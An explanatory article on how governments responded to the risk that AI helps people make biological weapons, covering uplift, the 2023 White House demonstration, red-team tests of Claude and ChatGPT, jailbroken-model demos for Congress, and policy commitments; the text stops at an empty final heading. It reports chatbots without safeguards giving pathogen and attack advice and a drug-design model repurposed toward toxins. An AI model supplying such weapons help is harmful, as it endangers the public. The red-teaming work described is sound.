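# Government responses to the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons

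## How could AI help someone make a biological weapon?

A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison from a living organism, that someone releases on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Several governments built such weapons in the twentieth century, and a few terrorist groups tried to. Since 2023 governments have worried that artificial intelligence (AI) could give people expertise they lack, or help experts design something worse than anything found in nature. They have responded by testing AI models, pressing developers to restrict them, and tightening checks on the companies that sell custom-made DNA.

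Deliberate releases of biological agents have been rare but could be catastrophic, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. They are rare partly because a biological weapon takes so much work to make. During the Second World War, the American programme employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one about 3,000, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, completed many of the steps but failed.

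### What an attack requires

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides making and using a biological weapon into five stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, producing enough of it, preparing it for release and delivering it.

Choosing an agent depends almost entirely on knowledge, much of which is in libraries and on the internet. Acquiring one requires physical material, either the organism itself or the ingredients to make it, and most people have no legitimate route to a dangerous organism. Production takes equipment and practical skill. Preparing the product for release is also laboratory work, in a specialism that few biologists learn. Delivery takes planning and some equipment. The attacker must succeed at every stage, so a plan can still fail at one stage despite a large gain at another. OpenAI, whose study tested only written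 answers, acknowledges that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

Much of the argument about AI concerns practical laboratory skill, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is unwritten or hard to put into words. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes several kinds. Some is muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, and a chatbot can do little about that. Some consists of small adjustments to a procedure that a colleague would mention if asked, and some comes from combining specialisms that one person rarely has. An AI assistant could plausibly help with the last two. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist, who could not complete a key laboratory step even though he had the written protocols. A patient adviser might have helped him complete it.

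*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Chemistry requires different skills from growing living things, so the case is only limited evidence about biological weapons, but it does show that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult bench work without an institution's support.

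Materials have become easier to get for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists cheaper synthetic DNA, standardised kits and ordinary laboratory machines that anyone can buy. It argues that scarcity used to be a free defence and that this defence is weakening. Anthropic sells the chatbot Claude and is describing a risk from its own product, so it has both inside knowledge and a stake in how people see the problem.

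### Chatbots and biological design tools

Two quite different sorts of software come up in this debate, and they raise different worries.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, including scientific papers, to write answers to questions. It might give an attacker access to existing knowledge. A search engine returns a list of pages, some of them wrong or contradictory, and the reader has to sort them out. A chatbot can combine many sources into one answer, explain it at the reader's level and, as Sandbrink notes, mention a factor the reader did not know to ask about. Unlike a web page, it can also respond when an experiment goes wrong. Chatbots sometimes make things up, and a confident false answer could waste an attacker's time, but Sandbrink expected in 2023 that this protection would weaken as the models improved.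 He also raised the possibility that a chatbot could make the work look achievable, leading more people to attempt it and increasing the chance that one succeeds.

The main concern about chatbots is that they may increase the number of people who can do what specialists already know how to do.

Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, learn from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design molecules or genomes. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia, generates new stretches of DNA. A related and much better-known program, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Using design tools well takes training, and testing their designs takes a laboratory, so they help people who are already skilled the most. Sandbrink suggests that the tools might eventually let experts make agents more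 harmful than natural evolution tends to produce, which would make the worst case worse. The tools might also make biological weapons more attractive to states if they made the weapons' effects more predictable. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they did not keep well and could have harmed its own troops.

The National Academies reported in 2025 that existing AI tools could design or redesign toxins, which would probably threaten people only on a local scale. The tools could also model a few of the traits that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but poor data and the complexity of biology limited what they could do. The National Academies found no tool that could design a virus from scratch.

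That last finding was soon out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and the model had a well-studied natural virus to start from. The paper also reports that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to a laboratory test.

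The distinction between the two kinds of software may not last either. A chatbot can already operate other programs for a user, and if it learns to run a design tool competently, a person with modest training could attempt designs that only experts can attempt now. Sandbrink thought this combination the most worrying, though he said in 2023 that most of the risks he described were still speculative.

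### Uplift

Uplift, a term used throughout the later evidence, is the increase in a person's ability to do a task with AI, compared with the same person using other resources, such as a search engine. The comparison is essential because dangerous information was on the internet long before chatbots, so a government learns very little from the fact that a chatbot can repeat some of it. OpenAI makes this argument for designing its own study to measure improvement over what people could already find.

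Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 volunteers try to answer difficult laboratory questions with a chatbot and a search engine, and 26 pass. Another 100 similar volunteers have only the search engine, and 20 pass. The measured uplift is six people in every hundred. Most of the 26 would probably have passed without the chatbot, so reporting their result alone would exaggerate the danger. The true uplift may even be zero, because with groups of this size, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten if the chatbot made no difference.

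The same six-point increase can also be proportionally larger for novices than for experts. If the pass rate among experts rose from 70% to 76%, they would succeed about 9% more often, while a rise from 20% to 26% among novices would mean 30% more successes. A government can't tell from the statistics alone which increase should worry it more, because that depends on what it fears.

Chan and colleagues argue that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of user. A beginner may gain less than someone with basic university training in biology, who can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A specialist mostly gains speed. A lone attacker still has to do the physical work alone, whereas an organised group can divide it. States already have so much capability that their relative gain is small, though a small gain for a state with a laboratory and trained staff could matter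 more than a large gain for an individual without those resources. The type of task matters too, since controlled experiments have so far found clearer uplift in computer work than in the laboratory.

### Dual use and the order for DNA

Almost everything described so far is "dual use", biologists' term for knowledge or equipment that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Such knowledge and equipment are common in the life sciences. To prepare for a dangerous change in a virus, for instance, scientists have to know what the change would be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants might escape people's immunity and to speed up vaccine development.

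A chatbot that refused every question about viruses could not help a medical student study them, but one that answered every question would sometimes help someone who intends harm. The National Academies note that basic research advances in small steps, which makes it very hard to decide in advance which findings should be secret. Judging requests by the user's intent would be better, but a model has only the text of a request and cannot check who wrote it.

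Synthetic DNA, too, has both legitimate and harmful uses. Thousands of ordinary laboratories depend on it. A researcher designs a sequence on a computer, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and sends the file to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. The DNA is a chemical, and turning it into anything alive takes considerable further skill.

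In 2017, two Canadian scientists bought DNA fragments from a commercial supplier and rebuilt an extinct animal virus in their own laboratory for about $100,000, according to CSIS. They did not use AI, and they were working towards better vaccines and cancer treatments. The news still caused alarm because it suggested that a small team might bring back a far more dangerous virus in the same way.

The order matters to governments because an AI-generated sequence can't harm anyone until it is turned into physical material. A company that checks the sequence and the customer before filling the order has a chance to stop that from happening.

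### Controls in force before 2023

Governments had three main lines of defence when chatbots arrived, and none of them placed a duty on the makers of AI models. The broadest was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and had 184 member states by 2022, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, but it has no inspectors. The second was the Federal Select Agent Program in the United States, which regulates laboratories that hold any of 63 dangerous organisms and toxins, by CSIS's count. Because the programme is built around a list of known organisms, it did little to cover new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable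 penalties beyond those of that programme. The third was voluntary screening by companies that sell DNA. In 2009 a group of them, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, adopted a common protocol for checking orders and customers, and in 2010 the US government issued guidance that encouraged all suppliers to screen.

### An early warning from drug discovery

Many officials first became aware of AI design through a demonstration in chemistry. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company to speak about misuse of its technology at a conference series on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The team admitted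 that they had never thought about such misuse before.

A company had a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally penalised any that looked poisonous. For an exercise, its team reversed that preference, and in under six hours the model produced 40,000 candidates that scored above the chosen threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) pointed out that the team withheld the details of the method and that nobody made any of the molecules.

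Critics found the alarm excessive. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied within weeks that the world already had enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. The toxicity figures were also only predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, takes the narrower view, which seems right, that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a beneficial model but left open whether the new molecules were poisonous. The exercise also did not measure uplift, because it had no comparison group and the people running it were professionals with decades of experience. A small toxic molecule is also far simpler to design than a virus.

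Officials still took notice. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins's slides for a later talk, lists who contacted him. The White House's science office and National Security Council were the first, in March 2022, eight months before the public release of ChatGPT. By June he was speaking to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. The FBI also phoned him.

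## What was the White House shown in 2023, and what did it prove?

In spring 2023, about a year after White House staff first contacted Ekins, another scientist came to warn them. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who ran the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients, that an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe, and that the ingredients could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly.

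In this account, the chatbot was Claude. Its developer, Anthropic, had hired Gryphon to find out how much Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, and it allowed Casagrande to brief the government on his findings. For the box, he turned to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who bought synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens that Claude had suggested. *Biological weapons from AI?*, by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), quotes Bloomberg's passage about the purchase. Claude had given tips on buying the DNA, which was not hard to get but could not infect anyone without technical laboratory work.

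Casagrande himself called the box a stunt. The public first heard of the briefing on 2 August 2024, when Bloomberg published a story by Riley Griffin, who had learned of the box from officials who were there. *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a Bloomberg podcast in which Griffin discussed her reporting, dates the briefing to April 2023, six months before President Biden's executive order on AI.

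### Two versions of the story

News organisations disagree about who questioned which chatbot and who put the box together. Bloomberg reported that Gryphon's testers posed as terrorists and questioned Claude, that Claude suggested the pathogen, and that Casagrande put the box together. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to the article, ChatGPT gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy, and he packed the test tubes into a box that a colleague took to the White House.

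Both versions could be partly right. Claude might have suggested the pathogen and ChatGPT might have helped with the shopping, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the conversations.

The source of the advice affects what officials could learn from it. Gryphon's experts used a version of Claude without the public version's safeguards. If the advice came from their tests, officials learned what information the model could provide, but very little about what an ordinary customer could get from it. If the advice came from Esvelt using the public version of ChatGPT, officials also learned that the safeguards on a product available to everyone had failed. In either case, the people asking the questions already knew a great deal of biology.

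### How Gryphon tested the models

Gryphon ran a red-team exercise, a test in which experts play the attacker to find out what harmful help a system can give. The fullest public description is Casagrande's *Written Statement* (2023), which he submitted to a Senate forum on AI that December. His staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity, wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need at every stage from choosing an agent to picking a target.

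A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost all of the questions accurately some of the time, and some critical ones nearly every time.

Being accurate "some of the time" is a weak standard. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model gets a question right one time in five. In ten attempts it will give at least one right answer about 89% of the time. An expert tester will recognise that answer, but a novice looking at ten conflicting answers may not. Errors also build up over a long plan. A model that is right 80% of the time on each of ten separate steps will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in its own account of the project, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), that causing harm often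 requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information.

Casagrande thought the models could help experienced scientists prepare an agent for release and choose the conditions for an attack, because scientists have no formal training in either. The models could help people with less training choose, obtain and work with a pathogen. One team member, who had done postdoctoral work in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. This is close to the kind of tacit knowledge that Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might supply. However, Casagrande doesn't describe any laboratory trial of the advice.

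Much of Casagrande's alarm came from comparing newer models with older ones. With the developers' help, the team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study in 2022 would probably have found a low risk, and that models that could truly help an attacker might be available by 2024. He was extrapolating from only about a year of progress, but Anthropic also found signs that larger models were more capable.

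Anthropic published its summary on 26 July 2023, after experts had spent more than 150 hours testing over six months. If the briefing took place in April, it fell partway through that period, and officials may have heard interim results. The company thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but said it was growing relatively fast, and warned that the risk could become real in two to three years, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It also found that changing how the model was trained and filtering its answers reduced harmful output, and it had applied both measures to the public version of Claude.

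Anthropic kept the details secret because they were sensitive, and had declined to comment further on the findings when Semafor published *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* in November 2023. Withholding the questions was sensible, but it left outsiders unable to check how the experts graded the answers.

Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande claimed to have measured uplift. Casagrande told the senators that red-teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to act on, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. Anthropic wanted developers to run that comparison repeatedly. Gryphon had already helped the research organisation RAND with a small early trial.

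### The classroom exercise at MIT

Another prominent warning that year also came from Esvelt, who conceived an exercise for an MIT course. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the exercise in June. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic.

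Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how scientists can make such organisms from synthetic DNA, pointed to detailed published methods and advised on getting the materials. They refused only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

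An hour-long classroom exercise is weak evidence for such a large claim. The researchers call the work a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments, and they kept no detailed records of the prompts. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they had some idea of what to look for. The exercise also had no control group. The students could use search engines on their own devices throughout, so there is no way to separate what the chatbots contributed from what the students could have found anyway. A few more groups with only a search engine would have made the result much more informative.

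Soice and colleagues concede that chatbots could not yet reliably take a non-expert through the whole process. They attribute this mainly to scientists' limited knowledge of which agents could cause a pandemic, and they judged that none of the four agents the chatbots suggested was especially likely to cause one if released deliberately. The chatbots also left out an essential requirement for one of the four, which a novice probably would not notice, though an expert would.

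The exercise and the box are not independent evidence, because Esvelt conceived the exercise and bought the DNA for the box. An official who had heard about both had therefore not heard from two unconnected groups. Esvelt is also affiliated with SecureDNA, a foundation that works on screening DNA orders. Universal screening is one of the paper's main recommendations, along with independent testing before release and removing the most dangerous publications from training data. These connections don't make Esvelt wrong, and he had warned about synthetic biology for years.

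### What the box could and could not show

Officials could reasonably conclude from the box that a chatbot could suggest a dangerous pathogen and explain what to buy, and that a scientist could then buy it. This was useful because it connected an abstract worry about software to a physical product that companies were selling, and suggested that governments might look at the sellers as well as the chatbots.

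But nobody had assembled the DNA in the tubes, so the briefing did not show whether a person, especially one without training, could follow the chatbot's advice to the end. It also covered only the early part of an attack, before production, preparation and delivery.

The demonstration also lacked a comparison with a search engine. Esvelt is a genetic engineer who specialises in these dangers, and he could very likely have drawn up the same shopping list without help. The Canadian scientists who rebuilt an extinct virus in 2017 bought their DNA without any AI. So the officials could have seen the same box even if chatbots made no difference. A year later, in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) still found only a few small published studies, and argued for judging the risk against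 tools that people already had.

A purchase by an MIT professor is weak evidence about what a terrorist could buy. Griffin explains that some DNA companies check who their customers are, and that an academic with a plausible reason to order raises less suspicion than a stranger. Esvelt's laboratory later investigated this further, and he reports in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that such material was surprisingly easy to order, even from companies that check for hazardous sequences.

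People who retold the story often claimed more than it could support. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, wrote that the stunt confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. He also called the contents of the box "easily available chemical ingredients", which makes them sound like household products. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) treats the box as a powerful message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons. Casagrande was more careful. He told the senators that he was surprised and dismayed by what the models could do, and urged developers to make them safe "before they can truly aid an adversary", which implies he thought they could not yet do so.

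In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi, who was working on pandemic preparedness at the White House in 2023, sets a stricter test than the retellings do. He argues that a model that can write a protocol is not equivalent to a person who can make the pathogen. He would look for evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, or that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He would also treat an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern as a warning. A sequence of concern is a stretch of genetic code linked to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. The 2023 box provides none of this evidence, since an expert bought the materials, the accounts describe no AI-designed sequence and nobody did any laboratory work.

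### Is synthetic DNA dangerous?

Three days after Bloomberg published its article, the blogger Chemjobber wrote that it was easy to fool people who aren't scientists. Chemjobber said Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant and claimed he could assemble a virus from it. Chemjobber also thought a would-be attacker would learn more from a university library than from ChatGPT.

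DNA in a tube is harmless, as the objection says. Asimov Press notes that if someone drank a vial of DNA encoding a deadly pathogen, their stomach acid would digest it, and that there are no known cases of bioterrorists using synthetic DNA. But the comparison with a steak goes too far, because a steak contains a cow's DNA, while DNA that encodes a virus contains the instructions for making that virus. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that laboratories have been able to make viruses from synthetic material since 2002.

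It is harder to say how much skill someone needs to make the virus from the blueprint. Esvelt often brings up the Aum Shinrikyo scientist who had graduate training in virology and still failed in the 1990s. In Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*, he says he finds it hard to imagine someone with that training failing today.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, is more sceptical. She told Semafor that each step requires different, highly trained experts, and that hands-on experience matters especially in biology because living material is fragile. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes a similar split in the wider field. Sceptics point to the many ways an attack can fail and to the absence of major attacks despite decades of warnings, while pessimists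 point to experiments in which scientists built powerful viruses from commercially available materials.

Esvelt's reply holds for people who already have graduate training in virology, but it doesn't support the idea that anyone with an internet connection could do the same. It also isn't mainly about AI, because cheap DNA and voluntary checks on orders help a trained virologist with or without a chatbot.

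### Later demonstrations to officials

Griffin said that the box "really struck the imagination of Washington". One of Anthropic's founders told her that the company had made changes to address the weaknesses Casagrande's team found. Other groups have since used the same approach with officials.

CivAI is a nonprofit that builds demonstrations of what AI can do. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen made an app that got popular models to give what looked like step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens, and to explain any step at the click of a button. By January 2026, when TIME published *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, the group had shown the app privately about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

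CivAI calls such evidence "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" because users can interact with it themselves. A congressional aide can see that a model answers, but that doesn't show the answer would work in a laboratory, and the TIME reporter admitted to having no way to tell. CivAI's other co-founder said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". Google said it could not verify research it had not been able to review. In Anthropic's own uplift trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models in the demonstration, had fallen below the company's threshold for danger.

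The app was better evidence about safeguards. It shocked staff in one congressional office because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this behaviour. Even if the instructions contained mistakes, the models should have refused to give them, so the lobbyists' assurance was too broad. But both models belonged to an older generation, and companies had strengthened the safeguards on newer ones.

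In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security hosted a closed-door session where members of Congress could question AI models without safeguards. A research centre of the Department of Homeland Security provided the demonstration. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the centre's researchers had asked models with and without safeguards to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The other examples in the report concern bombs, including a nuclear one, and mass shootings. None is biological, so the session provides little evidence about the risk of biological weapons, except that people can easily get models that don't refuse.

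AI companies also brief officials themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had recently held several briefings about biological dangers with the White House and about six agencies. Its source was an unnamed person who knew of the meetings.

More of the evidence became public in April 2026, when scientists who test chatbots shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times. The newspaper interviewed David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. He said the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it, and answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient. Another scientist asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word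 answer. It was not entirely accurate, but the scientist believed it could still have helped someone significantly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there is a difference between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act. Google said its experts had found some of the material harmless and already public, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests.

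The companies have an obvious interest in this answer, but they are right that an alarming transcript does not measure uplift. Even if the information was already public, though, a chatbot can still save an attacker time by gathering scattered facts. The same uncertainty applies to a real case in the article. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an Islamic State plot. An investigator said the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches, and OpenAI answered that he had sought information already accessible online.

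The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity, a check that the officials in 2023 do not seem to have had. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. Casagrande had made a similar point to the senators in 2023, saying that models could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also more concerned about experienced people than about beginners. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.

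## Why did governments treat the risk as urgent in 2023 and 2024?

By the end of 2023, nobody had shown that a chatbot could guide an amateur through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. People who wanted governments to act argued that models were improving too fast to wait for proof, and that the worst case was bad enough to justify acting even if it was unlikely. Anthropic also argued that governments already understood national security, so they and AI companies could work together on it.

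### A forecast of two to three years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the risk was urgent because AI was improving quickly. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) reported that the models of the time could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that, without suitable guardrails, models would fill in all the remaining steps in two or three years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported him as saying that risks on this timescale posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

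To support the forecast, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 6-fold to 20-fold growth a year, or about 30-fold to 400-fold over two years.

But these are inputs, and a model built with 400 times more of them isn't 400 times better at virology. There was less evidence from biology, and it came mainly from Gryphon and Anthropic's comparisons of weaker and stronger models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Semafor that people tend to assume new technologies will develop in a "linear and straightforward" way, and forget the difficulties their users face.

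Amodei's condition about guardrails was also easily lost. The spoken remarks quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* do not include it, and without it his warning sounds like a prediction.

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. In September 2024, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) still judged that even the most powerful models were not capable enough to pose such risks. It recommended that companies and governments agree in advance which protections to require if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. In June 2025, just before Amodei's period began, OpenAI warned that its future models would carry a higher risk (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). A year later, Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft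 set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported that the heads of the three companies had gone to Congress together with their concerns about AI and biological weapons. In September 2026, after the period had ended, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) described companies rushing to reduce the threat.

Amodei was right that AI companies would grow more concerned, but their warnings don't show that AI can now supply "all the missing pieces". The lack of a known AI-assisted mass attack doesn't prove him wrong either, because he was forecasting what models could do without guardrails, and companies have since added them. Only tests in which people try to do the work with help from unguarded models could settle whether he was right.

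### The size of the worst case

COVID-19 had just shown how much damage a pandemic could do. Alexander Berger ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded pandemic prevention for years. He told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) that critics used to deride this work as speculative, and that when COVID emerged "we wished we had done more sooner". He said that data about catastrophes is limited because they haven't happened yet, and that this is no reason to dismiss the risk.

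Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer made a similar argument in October 2023, telling reporters that experts disagreed about catastrophic AI risks, but "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk".

The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how much AI raises the chance of an attack, which nobody knew. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would kill ten million people. If AI added a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack each year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and governments should spend a great deal to prevent it. If AI added a one-in-a-million chance, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. A researcher in Washington complained to Politico that policymakers had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all.

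COVID-19 also provides no evidence about whether AI makes a deliberate pandemic more likely. It supports measures that help in any pandemic, whatever its cause, such as faster vaccines, more strongly than it supports restricting chatbots.

In a later study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks. They gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The 12% is an opinion about a much broader set of events than biological attacks, because the category covers more than biology and the researchers counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe.

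### A subject that governments already knew

When Anthropic published its red-team results in July 2023, it pointed out that governments were "naturally familiar" with national security, and that the security services already had experts who could help define threats and design tests. Officials could also receive details that a company would not publish. Anthropic was briefing governments and other AI developers privately, and was setting up a process for companies to report such risks to each other.

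TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that both Democrats and Republicans expressed alarm about biological weapons at Amodei's hearing. In November, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together companies, officials and nonprofits to discuss how to govern AI in biology, and published the results as *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023).

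All this helps explain why governments could act quickly, but it isn't evidence that the danger was large. Focusing on an easy subject can also lead governments to neglect a harder one. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Politico that very few of the groups warning him about catastrophe were also asking him to regulate biased facial recognition.

### From warnings to commitments

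On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test major new models for dangerous abilities. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists biological, chemical and radiological risks first among the subjects to test, including ways a system could make weapons easier to design or acquire. The companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations, except for details too dangerous to release, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments.

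Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The testing promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it excluded Claude 2 and GPT-4, which the MIT students had used a few weeks earlier. The text also set no pass mark and no penalty, so a company could test a model, find a problem and still release it without breaking the promise.

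Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is slightly weaker than the July text because it adds that companies will examine biological and other risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

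Anthropic had advocated for the July commitments, but Amodei asked Congress to go further by making testing mandatory and requiring models to meet set standards before release. He acknowledged that this might slow AI development substantially.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In a speech on 26 October 2023 (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*), he warned that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons" and announced that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Computer Weekly reported that he told people not to lose sleep over the risks, and that critics accused him of prioritising speculative dangers over harms AI was already causing.

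The AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and governments signed a joint declaration, and ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* lists the United States, China, India and the European Union among them. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting both the United States and China to sign this statement of concern was an achievement, but the statement did not commit either country to test or restrict anything.

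The Senate took up the subject on 6 December at a forum called "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of a series of meetings that Schumer held to prepare for AI legislation. Casagrande wrote his statement for this forum.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who worked with Schumer on AI, told reporters that month that the thought of a biological war using AI kept him up at night. But he was unwilling to slow American AI companies significantly while Chinese firms advanced quickly. Many of the officials who called the risk urgent in 2023 did not force companies to do anything about it.

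### Andrew Ng's objection

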